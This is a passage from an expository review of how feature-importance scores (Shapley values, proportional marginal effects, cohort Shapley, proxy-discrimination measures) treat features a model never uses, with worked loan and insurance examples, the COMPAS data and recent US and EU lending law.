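The opposing argument is that an audit for redlining needs a way to study features the model never received. *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* argues that if the auditor changes only the race column, any algorithm that leaves out race would automatically count as fair.

The systemic score of a feature the model never reads depends on the model as well as the data. Suppose income and home value have a correlation of 0.9, and years in the current job are unrelated to both. Home value gets a positive systemic score if the lender uses only income, and zero if the lender uses only years in the job. The applicants are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the model.

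The argument for a positive score leaves out simpler tests, such as measuring the gap in predictions between racial groups. An audit needs some measure of how predictions vary with race, but it doesn't have to be an importance score.

### The Shapley value and the dummy axiom

Much of the debate concerns the *Shapley value*, which Datta and colleagues used to divide a set's influence among its features. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings. Each member gets the average of what they add over all possible orders of joining. Suppose Ann and Ben earn 100 dollars together, while Ann alone would earn 60 and Ben alone 20. If Ann starts, she adds 60 dollars and Ben adds 40. If Ben starts, he adds 20 and Ann adds 80. Averaging over both orders gives Ann 70 dollars and Ben 30.

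Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four axioms. The shares add up to the team's total (efficiency). Two members who always add the same amount get the same share (symmetry). If the team does two jobs, each member's share of the combined earnings is the sum of their shares from each job (additivity). A member who never adds anything, whoever else is on the team, gets nothing (the *dummy axiom*).

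To apply this to a model, the auditor treats the features as team members and defines what each set of features earns. The dummy axiom gives an unused feature zero credit only if adding it to any set leaves the earnings unchanged, so whether the axiom settles the debate depends on this definition. For a single applicant, a set's earnings are usually the model's average prediction when the auditor knows only those features. The model still needs values for all its inputs, so the auditor has to fill in the missing ones.

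### Two ways to fill in missing features

Suppose the lender's formula is income alone, f = x₁. The auditor's table also includes home value, x₂, which the formula does not use. Both features are standardised and normally distributed, and their correlation is 0.9. One applicant is 1 standard deviation above average on both, so their prediction is 1, compared with an average prediction of 0. The auditor wants to divide that difference between the two features.

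With *independent replacement*, the auditor fills in missing features with values from randomly chosen applicants, regardless of the known features. Datta and colleagues' method does this. An auditor who knows only the home value fills in a random income, so the average prediction stays at 0. Home value adds nothing whether it comes first or second, so it gets 0 and income gets 1.

With *conditioning*, the auditor fills in missing features from applicants who match the known ones. Applicants with a home value of 1 have an average income of 0.9, so learning the home value first moves the average prediction from 0 to 0.9. Learning it after income adds nothing. Home value therefore gets 0.45, the average of 0.9 and 0, and income gets 0.55. If the applicant's home value were 1.4 instead of 1, home value would get 0.63 and income only 0.37, even though the formula uses only income.

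Both results satisfy the dummy axiom. Home value is a dummy under independent replacement, but not under conditioning, because it helps the auditor guess the applicant's income. Two people can therefore accept all four axioms and still disagree about whether the unused feature is important.

Even a slight dependence between features makes the share positive. Mase and colleagues give the example of the formula x₁ − 2x₂ with three yes-or-no features, the third of which is unused. If all eight combinations are equally common, the unused feature gets 0 for the person they examine. If one combination is impossible and the other seven are still equally common, it gets about 0.03, although the formula is the same.

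Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two methods a catch-22. Independent replacement produces the same kind of impossible rows as ordinary shuffling. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) reports that such rows inflated the scores of two features in Boston housing data, though a random forest's scores were much less affected than those of other models. A dishonest developer can also exploit the impossible rows. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on realistic rows but behave differently on artificial ones, so that the explanation looks fair. A low score under independent replacement therefore does not prove that a model doesn't use race.

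Conditioning avoids impossible rows, but it requires knowing how the features depend on each other. With 20 features, there are more than a million sets to condition on, and the auditor has to estimate most of these relationships from limited data.

### One formula, four answers

The Shapley effects from sensitivity analysis measure a feature's importance across all applicants rather than for one person. The value of a set of features is the share of the output's variance that the set predicts.

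When the formula is income alone, income explains all of the variance and home value explains 0.9², or 0.81. Home value adds 0.81 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its Shapley effect is the average, 0.405. The systemic share uses the covariances with the score, which are 1 for income and 0.9 for home value. These give raw scores of 2 and 1.62, so home value's share is 1.62/3.62, or 0.448.

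| Score | Income (used) | Home value (unused) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct share | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley effect | 0.595 | 0.405 |
| Systemic share | 0.552 | 0.448 |
| Proportional marginal effect | 1 | 0 |

Like systemic shares, Shapley effects depend on which columns the auditor includes. Kumar and colleagues show that adding a redundant column can change Shapley values based on conditioning, so two fairness audits of the same model may disagree. Suppose the auditor adds an exact copy of home value. Each of the two identical columns now adds 0.81 only when it comes first among the three columns, which happens in a third of the orders, so each gets 0.27. The share of income, the only column the formula uses, falls from 0.595 to 0.46, which is less than the two unused columns' combined 0.54. If the unused feature were race, adding a column with the same information would lower its share from 40.5%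 to 27%.

As a remedy, Frye and colleagues propose counting only the orders in which causes come before their effects. In the original two-column table, home value would get 0.81 if the auditor assumed it influences income, and 0 if the auditor assumed the reverse. Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior knowledge a significant limitation. An assumed causal order is easier to defend for race, because income cannot influence it. Race would then come first and get full credit for everything it predicts.

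### How proportional marginal effects secure the zero

In *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022) call the positive share that an unused feature can receive "Shapley's joke". They wanted the shares of variance to still add up to 1, but with unused features receiving 0. Their *proportional marginal effects* (PME) differ from Shapley effects in two ways.

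PME scores each set of features by the variance in the prediction that the other features cannot explain, instead of the variance that the set explains by itself. Home value on its own scores 0, because income alone determines the prediction. Income on its own scores 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, because home value leaves that much of the variance unexplained. The two features together score 1.

PME also divides the earnings among the features differently. Together, Ann and Ben earn 20 dollars more than their separate earnings added up. The Shapley value splits this surplus equally, while the proportional rule splits it in the ratio of their separate earnings, 60 to 20, so Ann gets 75 dollars in total and Ben gets 25. Income and home value have separate earnings of 0.19 and 0, so income gets the whole surplus.

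Neither change is enough by itself. The table shows home value's share under each combination.

| What a set of features earns | Shapley division | Proportional division |
|---|---|---|
| The variance it predicts by itself | 0.405 | 0.448 |
| The variance that other features cannot predict | 0.405 | 0 |

The share of 0.448 equals the systemic share. For a linear formula, Dorador's score also divides the total in proportion to the variance each feature predicts by itself.

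With more than two features, PME averages over the orders but gives more weight to those in which earnings build up slowly. Earnings stay at zero while only unused features have joined, so the orders that begin with all the unused features receive all the weight, and in those orders the unused features add nothing. Herin and colleagues proved that, if no feature is an exact function of the others, unused features get exactly zero and every other feature gets a positive share. In the loan example, PME gives income and home value 50% each and A nothing, the same as their direct shares.

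The zero is harder to establish when a proxy is nearly perfect. If income and home value had a correlation of 0.999, income's own contribution would be only 0.002, and the auditor would have to distinguish this from home value's 0 using limited data. If the two columns were identical, the PME formula would give each half the importance, because no record of these applicants could show which column the lender uses. An auditor who can query the model can find out more easily by changing home value alone and checking whether the prediction changes.

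Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, adapt PME to noisy data, where an estimate for an irrelevant feature is rarely exactly zero. Their method, PRIME, first selects the features needed to predict the average outcome, then computes PME for those features and sets the rest to zero. This also reduces computation, since 20 features have over a million subsets but a selection of five has only 32. They prove that, in theory, selecting a few unnecessary features does not change the shares, as long as only one smallest set of features fully predicts the outcome.

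Cho and Joseph call a positive score for an unused feature "a serious issue" because it can mislead someone who wants to know which inputs matter. In their example, the output is x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃, and x₃ has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. The Shapley effect gives x₃ about 20% of the importance, while PME gives it 0.00005%. When many columns are perfectly correlated, the Shapley effect divides the importance among so many of them that even the inputs in the formula get almost none.

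These are faults for an analyst choosing which measurements to keep. But Cho and Joseph want to find the inputs behind an outcome, so they treat a proxy as a distraction, while an auditor may be looking for proxies. Herin and colleagues are less critical of the positive score and recommend reporting both PME and the Shapley effect. PME would show that the formula does not use home value, and the Shapley effect would show that home value is still strongly related to the lender's scores.

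### Race in the COMPAS scores

The recidivism score COMPAS does not take race as an input, so an auditor who wants to measure its reliance on race needs an importance score for an unused feature. Outsiders cannot query COMPAS, and both Fisher and colleagues and Adler and colleagues could study it only through stand-in models. However, outsiders do have its predictions for the Broward County defendants.

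*Cohort Shapley* needs only a table of people, their features and the predictions they received. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2020), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, introduced it as a method that changes what the auditor knows about a person instead of changing the person's features. It works as follows:

1. Choose a person whose prediction needs explaining.
2. For each feature, decide who counts as similar to that person, such as people of the same sex or in the same age band.
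3. For each set of features, find the cohort of people who are similar on all of them, and average their predictions.
4. Reveal the features one at a time and record how far each one moves the cohort's average. Then average these movements over all orders.

The four applicants in the first loan example have an average score of 5. Revealing that applicant 1 belongs to group B narrows the cohort to applicants 1 and 2, whose average is 3. Revealing applicant 1's income or home value instead leaves only applicant 1, whose score is also 3. Whichever feature is revealed first therefore lowers the average by 2 points, and revealing the others doesn't change it further. Each feature comes first in a third of the orders, so race, income and home value each get −0.67. If race were the only column in the table, it would get −2.

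*Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* applies the method to the 5,278 Black and White defendants in the COMPAS data. It uses race, sex, age in three bands, number of prior offences in five bands, and whether the charge was a felony. COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10, and the analysis treats a rating of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending.

The impact of race was positive for every Black defendant and negative for every White defendant. On average, learning a defendant's race raised the predicted rate of reoffending by 6.7 percentage points for Black defendants and lowered it by 10.1 points for White defendants. The average effects were larger among men (7.2 and −11.2 points) than among women (4.5 and −6.5 points).

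Because Shapley values add up, the average impacts of the five features also account for the whole gap between the two groups, which is about 25 percentage points. Race accounts for about 17 of those points, and prior offences, age and the type of charge account for most of the rest.

This result could arise even if COMPAS had no access to race. COMPAS used more features than the public data contain, and race can receive credit for a missing feature that correlates with it. The age bands may also shift credit to race. A 26-year-old and a 44-year-old count as similar in age, so if Black defendants tend to be younger within that band, some of the effect of age will show up as an effect of race.

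Mase and colleagues cite an analysis by Rudin and colleagues that found no evidence that COMPAS scores depend on race except through age and criminal history. This does not contradict the cohort Shapley result, because Rudin and colleagues asked whether race still mattered after accounting for those features, while cohort Shapley divides the credit between race and those features. *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* draws no conclusion about whether COMPAS is fair and warns that a missing variable could change the size or even the sign of some effects.

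The same method also works on actual reoffending, where the average impact of race was 0.032 for Black defendants and −0.048 for White defendants, about half as large as for the predictions. No model produced these outcomes, so the figures can describe only the data. This supports the argument that a conditional score does not measure only what a model does.

Black defendants reoffended less often than COMPAS predicted, and White defendants more often. The average impact of race on the outcome minus the prediction was −0.036 for Black defendants and 0.054 for White defendants. Both averages remained clearly different from zero when Mase and colleagues randomly reweighted the data 1,000 times. Even so, they consider the data probably inadequate for judging COMPAS, partly because the defendants were awaiting trial and may not resemble the people its developers designed it for.

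### Facts, questions and reporting

In the example where the formula uses only income, changing home value never changes a lender's score, but home value predicts 81% of the variance in those scores. The two sides can accept both facts. They disagree about which one the word "importance" should describe.

More experiments would not settle this question. Mase and colleagues point out that researchers can test prediction methods against known outcomes, but have no known true attributions to test importance scores against. Fiona Ewald and colleagues conclude that no single importance score can show more than one type of association, according to a summary by the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML, 2025).

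The choice of definition still matters to people who read the results. A loan applicant told that home value has an importance of 40.5% may wrongly conclude that renovating the house would improve the score. A regulator told that race has an importance of zero may conclude that the lender's scores are unrelated to race. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Model independent feature attributions*, observe that people in high-risk settings may rely on a claim that a feature is important without knowing whether the claim describes the model or the process behind the data.

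An audit report should therefore state whether the model uses the feature and give its direct score, even if that is zero. For any other score, readers need to know how the auditor filled in missing features, which they may not be able to tell from the software's name. Kumar and colleagues found that KernelSHAP, a widely used program for computing Shapley values, is defined in terms of conditioning but in practice draws the missing features independently. The original TreeSHAP does condition, but it takes its information from the trees themselves, so it cannot give credit to a feature they never used.

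The report should also list every column in the analysis and describe the people it covers, since both affect the result. For COMPAS, an accurate statement would be: "Race is not an input. Among 5,278 defendants in one Florida county, learning that a defendant was Black raised the predicted rate of reoffending by an average of 6.7 percentage points, with credit divided among race, sex, age band, prior offences and type of charge."

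## When reliance on a correlated feature is proxy discrimination

An auditor who finds a positive systemic score for race may be tempted to reason like this:

1. Race has a positive score, so the model uses features that carry information about race.
2. The model uses those features, so it relies on race.
3. The model relies on race, so the lender discriminates by proxy.

A positive score too large to be due to chance is good evidence that the model uses features that carry information about race. If a linear model doesn't take race as an input, its predictions can correlate with race only if at least one of its features does.

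A feature may carry information about race and also predict repayment for unrelated reasons, so a lender's model that uses the feature does not necessarily rely on race. Whether the lender discriminates also depends on the law, and often on the lender's reasons for using the feature, which importance scores don't measure.

### One formula with different histories

A feature can gain weight in a model because the lender dropped race before training. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, give the example of loan clerks who set interest rates by the formula

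rate = base rate − salary − race,

where race is positive for White applicants and negative for everyone else. A lender then trains a model on the clerks' past decisions. The data also show how wealthy each applicant's postcode is. The clerks ignored this, but it has a correlation of r with race. If the lender includes race in training, the model learns the clerks' formula and gives the postcode no weight. If the lender drops race, the model uses the postcode to guess the missing term:

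rate = base rate − salary − r × postcode wealth.

Suppose r is 0.6, salary is unrelated to race and postcode, and the two racial groups are equally large, with race coded as 1 and −1. The clerks charged non-White applicants 2 points more than White applicants with the same salary. The model charges non-White applicants 0.72 points more on average, so dropping race narrowed the gap. But the model also charges White applicants more if they live in poor postcodes, which the clerks did not do.

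Now suppose a second lender trains a model on what past loans cost. Costs were lower for applicants with higher salaries. They were also lower in wealthy postcodes, because homes there kept their value, so the lender lost less when a borrower defaulted. Among applicants with the same salary and postcode, race made no difference to costs. If the effect of the postcode is 0.6, the second lender's model has the same formula as the first's.

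| | Trained on the clerks' rates | Trained on loan costs |
|---|---|---|
| Average extra rate for non-White applicants | 0.72 points | 0.72 points |
| Direct share of race | 0% | 0% |
| Systemic share of race | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| Weight of postcode after retraining with race | 0 | −0.6 |
| Weight of race after retraining with race | −1 | 0 |

An auditor cannot tell these lenders apart using a score based only on the formula and the applicants' features, because the formulas are identical and the applicants could be too. The auditor also needs the outcomes that each lender used for training. If the auditor then retrains both models with race as an input, the postcode loses all its weight in the first model and keeps it in the second.

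Fagan's *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* describes a similar test for a bank that predicts default perfectly from two features, a change of last name and the number of joint bank accounts. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, both features lose all their predictive power. Divorced people in the example really do default more often, so the bank isn't copying biased decisions. But the two features predict default only through marital status.

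The retraining test can make a legitimate feature look like a proxy, because race may gain weight by standing in for something missing from the data, such as family wealth. The test can also miss a lender's redlining. Grabowicz and colleagues describe clerks who can't see an applicant's race and raise rates in poor postcodes instead. If those clerks gave the postcode a weight of 0.6, a model trained on their decisions would have the same formula as the other two. Adding race would not change the postcode's weight, because the clerks based their rates on postcodes. A feature's ability to predict the outcome in its own right therefore counts in its favour only if the outcome is free of discrimination.

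The other features can also reflect discrimination. If employers underpaid non-White applicants, a formula that uses salary passes that discrimination on to borrowers. Grabowicz and colleagues suggest removing the influence of race from salary before using it in the formula. They contrast this with graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women applied more often to departments with low admission rates. Because the overall process was found lawful, they consider it acceptable for a model to use the applicant's choice of department, even though it correlates with gender.

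To stop other features from acting as proxies for race, they train the model with race and then average its predictions for each applicant over the racial mix of the whole population. This gives the postcode a weight of 0 with the clerks' data, but the weight stays at −0.6 with the loan costs.

They tested this on simulated yes-or-no decisions that depended on two features and a protected attribute. As the correlation between one feature and the attribute rose, a logistic regression trained without the attribute relied more on that feature. With the averaging method, the feature's influence stayed about the same as in the full model.

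Forcing equal results for both groups can create new proxies. In a second simulation, only one feature affected the decisions, and it correlated with the attribute. Models trained under a fairness constraint, such as equal acceptance rates, also used an irrelevant feature whose correlation with the attribute helped them meet the constraint. A model with a small gap between groups can therefore still contain proxies.

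### Association and influence

Yeom and colleagues define proxy use from the model's formula and the applicants' features, without using the outcomes. A component (a version of the formula with some weights reduced) is a proxy if its *association*, the squared correlation with the protected attribute, and its *influence*, the share of the model's variance, each pass a threshold.

The systemic score combines a feature's weight in the model and its correlation with race into one number. A feature with a weight of 0.36 and a perfect correlation with race contributes as much to the score as one with a weight of 3.6 and a correlation of 0.1. With separate thresholds for weight and correlation, the auditor can see whether a model makes slight use of a near copy of race or heavy use of a feature barely related to it.

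A model has infinitely many components because each weight can be reduced by any amount. The search therefore looks for the most influential component among those that pass the association threshold. In the loan example with many applicants, the whole formula has an association of 0.225 with A, and income alone has 0.25. If the threshold is 0.24, the search keeps income at full weight and adds as much home value as the threshold allows, which is 47% of its original weight. The resulting component's variance is 55% of the model's, so the component is a proxy at any influence threshold up to 0.55.

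The exact search problem is hard to solve reliably when there are many features, so Yeom and colleagues also use an approximate version that replaces a component's standard deviation with the sum of the standard deviations of its terms. This sum is never smaller than the component's actual standard deviation, so the approximate search can't miss a proxy, but it can flag components that aren't proxies. The approximate search took less than a second on each of their two datasets.

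One dataset came from the Strategic Subject List, which Chicago police used to estimate people's risk of being involved in a shooting. Yeom and colleagues could not query the police model, so they trained a linear stand-in on its eight inputs and analysed 290,085 people. The stand-in explained about 80% of the variance in the police model's scores. With the threshold for association with race set at 0.02, the most influential component had 23% of the model's variance. At 0.05, which they suggest as a sensible upper limit for the threshold, the most influential component had less than 1%. They conclude that the model contains only weak proxies for race.

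They used the other dataset to train a deliberately naive model that predicts violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities. They removed the columns that measured race directly, which left 90 features. The protected attribute was the percentage of Black residents minus the percentage of White residents. One component, made up of 58 features, had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. No single feature had an association above 0.73, so an auditor who checked features one at a time would have underestimated the strongest proxy.

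The association with race was 0.48 for actual crime rates and 0.65 for the model's predictions. Part of this increase, which Yeom and colleagues describe as the model amplifying bias, is automatic. If a model's features predict race well, its least-squares predictions have nearly the same covariance with race as the outcomes do. The predictions vary less than the outcomes, so their correlation with race is higher.

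This definition treats the two lenders with the same formula alike. The postcode term has an association of 0.36 with race and an influence of 0.26 for both lenders, so both formulas contain a proxy at the same thresholds. To allow for legitimate uses, Yeom and colleagues let the auditor exempt one feature. A proxy is excused if it stops being a proxy without the exempt feature and is not much more strongly associated with the attribute than that feature.

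In the Chicago data, exempting gang membership as a plausible cause of involvement in violence lowered the strongest association among the remaining components from above 0.06 to below 0.033. This drop supports the model's defenders only if the exemption is justified. If police recorded gang membership more readily for Black residents, exempting it would hide the most important proxy. In the crime-rate model, exempting any single feature made little difference because other features contained almost the same information.

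### The distance to a price without proxying

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, also use the outcomes. They start with the *best-estimate price*, the expected cost of a policyholder given every feature, including a protected attribute such as ethnicity. An insurer that leaves ethnicity out charges the *unawareness price*, the expected cost given only the other features. This price is the average of the best-estimate prices for each ethnic group, weighted by the probability that someone with those features belongs to that group. A driver whose car and address are typical of a high-cost group therefore pays more, even if they belong to another group.

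In their definition, a price is free of proxy discrimination if these weights are the same for everyone:

price = c + v₁ × (best estimate for group 1) + v₂ × (best estimate for group 2) + …

The constant c can be any number. The weights v are nonnegative and add up to at most 1, so an insurer may mix the best estimates with a flat price. The measure of proxy discrimination, PD, is the mean squared distance from the insurer's price to the nearest price of this form, divided by the variance of the insurer's price. It ranges from 0 to 1.

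They measure the group gap separately as UF, the share of price variance that lies between groups. UF is the full first-order index that Bénesse and colleagues applied to fairness.

In their example, a risk factor x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the probability of belonging to the high-cost group equals x. The expected cost is ½ + x, plus 1 for members of that group. The unawareness price is therefore ½ + 2x. Half of the slope is the effect of x itself, and the other half comes from using x to infer the policyholder's group. The table compares this price with two others that have the same average premium.

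| Price | Average gap between groups | UF | PD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + x | 0.33 | 1/3 | 0 |
| ½ + 2x | 0.67 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 3x | 1 | 1/3 | 4/9 |

The price 1 + x is free of proxy discrimination but still differs between groups, because the high-cost group has higher values of x. The price 3x rises faster with x than costs justify, which raises PD without making the price more accurate. UF is the same for all three because it doesn't change when an insurer stretches or shrinks all its prices.

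PD also separates the two lenders. UF is 0.10 for both, but PD is 0.26 for the lender that trained on the clerks' rates and 0 for the one that trained on loan costs. More generally, Lindholm and colleagues prove that the unawareness price has a PD of 0 whenever the attribute doesn't help predict the outcome once the other features are known. For the same reason, PD would be 0 for a lender that copied the redlining clerks if the auditor used the clerks' rates as the outcome.

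Allowing a flat price in the mix means that PD can also miss cases where a model uses x as a proxy for group membership. Suppose that policyholders with higher values of x were less likely to belong to the high-cost group. This would partly offset the direct effect of x on cost, so the unawareness price would rise less steeply than 1 + x. PD would be 0, because mixing the best estimates with a flat price could produce the same price. The insurer's model would still use x to predict each policyholder's group.

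### Tracing the distance to features

Lindholm and colleagues take the difference between each policyholder's price and the nearest price without proxying, treat it as the output of a model, and use first-order indices and Shapley effects to attribute it to features. For the lender that trained on the clerks' rates, the difference depends only on the postcode, so the postcode accounts for all of PD and salary for none.

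*Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination* (Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu, 2026) instead splits each feature's effect on the price into a direct effect and a proxy effect. With two groups, the proxy effect is the rate at which the probability of belonging to one group changes with the feature, multiplied by the difference between the two groups' best-estimate prices for otherwise identical people. In the example with a price of ½ + 2x, both factors are 1, so the slope of 2 is the sum of a direct effect of 1 and a proxy effect of 1.

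If either quantity is zero, there is no proxy effect. A systemic score reflects the link between features and group but not the price difference between otherwise identical people, so it can't distinguish the two lenders. Abootalebi and colleagues applied their method to two insurance datasets and found weak but systematic proxy effects related to gender.

Lindholm and colleagues tested PD on car insurance data from a large multinational insurer. The data covered 165,511 policy-years and 41,608 claims from around the turn of the century. The insurer recorded each customer's ethnicity but did not use it for pricing. The researchers identified the five ethnic groups only by number to protect the insurer. Group 1 made 36 claims per 100 policy-years, compared with 23 to 26 in the other groups. The researchers used neural networks to estimate expected claims.

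| Price | UF | PD |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate, using ethnicity | 0.089 | 0.0092 |
| Unawareness price | 0.064 | 0.0028 |
| Discrimination-free price | 0.053 | 0 |

The discrimination-free price averages the best estimates over the ethnic mix of all customers, as Grabowicz and colleagues do with race. It removes all proxy discrimination but leaves more than four fifths of the unawareness price's UF. By this definition, most of the difference between ethnic groups comes from features that predict claims in their own right.

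A PD of 0.0028 means that prices typically differed from the nearest price without proxying by about 5% of their standard deviation. Some customers were affected more, and PD was highest for drivers aged around 20 in group 1. For some members of this group, the predicted number of claims per year was up to 0.06 higher than under the nearest price without proxying. The average for all customers was 0.25 claims per year.

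Covariate 17, a feature the paper leaves unnamed for confidentiality, accounted for the largest part of PD. About 17% of group 1 had the third of the feature's five levels, compared with less than 2% of every other group. An insurer could use this result to decide which feature to examine first.

Two other features received negative Shapley effects. Lindholm and colleagues suggest that these features reduce proxy discrimination, but exact Shapley effects of this kind can't be negative, because learning one more feature never reduces the variance an auditor can predict. The negative values more likely come from the approximation the paper uses to compute them.

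### Which features produce the group gap

An auditor may only want to know which features produce the group gap, whether or not they predict the outcome legitimately. *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation* proposes two scores for this. The *occlusion* score compares the group gaps of two models, one trained with the feature and one without it. The *permutation* score compares the gap of a model trained on the original data with the gap of one trained after shuffling the feature. A negative score means the feature makes the gap larger.

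Both scores compare separately trained models, so unlike Datta and colleagues' method, they don't measure how much a feature contributes to the gap in the model already in use.

The paper tests the scores on simulated data with 1,000 rows and ten features, where a fifth of the people belong to the protected group. The first five features affect the outcome about equally. The first two also average 1 higher in the protected group. With random forests, both scores are strongly negative for these two features, as intended.

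Dropping a feature and retraining can understate how much that feature contributes to the gap between the groups. If a linear formula for these data gives each of the five features a weight of 5, the gap is 10 points, and the first two features contribute 5 points each. Shuffling one of them in the fitted formula removes its 5 points. If the analyst instead drops it and retrains, the other's weight rises to about 5.7 because the two features correlate, so the gap falls by only about 4.3 points. Weight shifted in the same way when the lender dropped race.

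The simulation also shows that a feature can contribute to a gap without proxy discrimination. The outcome depends only on the features, so group membership adds no information about it once they are known. A model that learned the true relationship would have a PD of 0, even though two of its features would have strongly negative fairness scores.

The paper also applies the occlusion score to the Adult data on 45,222 people, with gender as the protected attribute. After conversion to yes-or-no columns, the data have 96 features, so training a separate full model without each one would be slow. The paper instead trains 2,000 small random forests, each on a random fifth of the rows and a random fifth of the columns. A feature's score compares the average fairness of the forests trained without it with the average for all forests.

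"Relationship: Husband" had the most negative fairness score, which makes sense because the column is closely tied to gender. Working hours also had a negative fairness score, but removing them would make the predictions less accurate.

Each forest includes only a fifth of the columns, so when a forest includes "Husband", any given substitute for it is usually missing. This helps the method detect features that overlap with others. However, the score describes a collection of small forests, and a lender's single model might divide its reliance on gender differently among "Husband", marital status and other columns.

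The score also doesn't show whether being a husband helps predict income once gender is known. An auditor could test this by adding gender to the model and checking how much of the effect of "Husband" remains.

### Evidence under credit and insurance law

From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, included an "effects test", under which a neutral lending practice could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed a protected group. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in April 2026, effective 21 July, and stated that the act does not recognise such liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the agency now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. But using neutral criteria as deliberate proxies still counts as intentional discrimination,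 according to Financial Services Perspectives (2026). To prove that a proxy was deliberate, an auditor would need evidence of why the lender chose the feature, such as internal records. A retraining test might support the case by showing that the feature predicts nothing beyond race, but neither a group gap nor a systemic score shows intent. Civil rights and community groups challenged the rule in a Massachusetts federal court in October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

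The rule does not affect the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, or state laws. New Jersey has its own new disparate-impact rule, which mortgage lenders are trying to block in court (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Where disparate impact still applies, the evidence usually starts with a gap between groups. Fagan explains that a lender can then defend a practice by showing a legitimate business need that no less discriminatory method would meet, so the auditor also has to compare the accuracy and group gaps of alternative models. EU Directive 2004/113/EC similarly treats a neutral practice as indirect discrimination if it puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. An auditor of an insurer would therefore start with the price gap between women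 and men, and could use PD to examine how much of the pricing reflects risk. Lindholm and colleagues caution that even a low PD may concern insurance regulators, because the bias is systematic and can fall mainly on one group.
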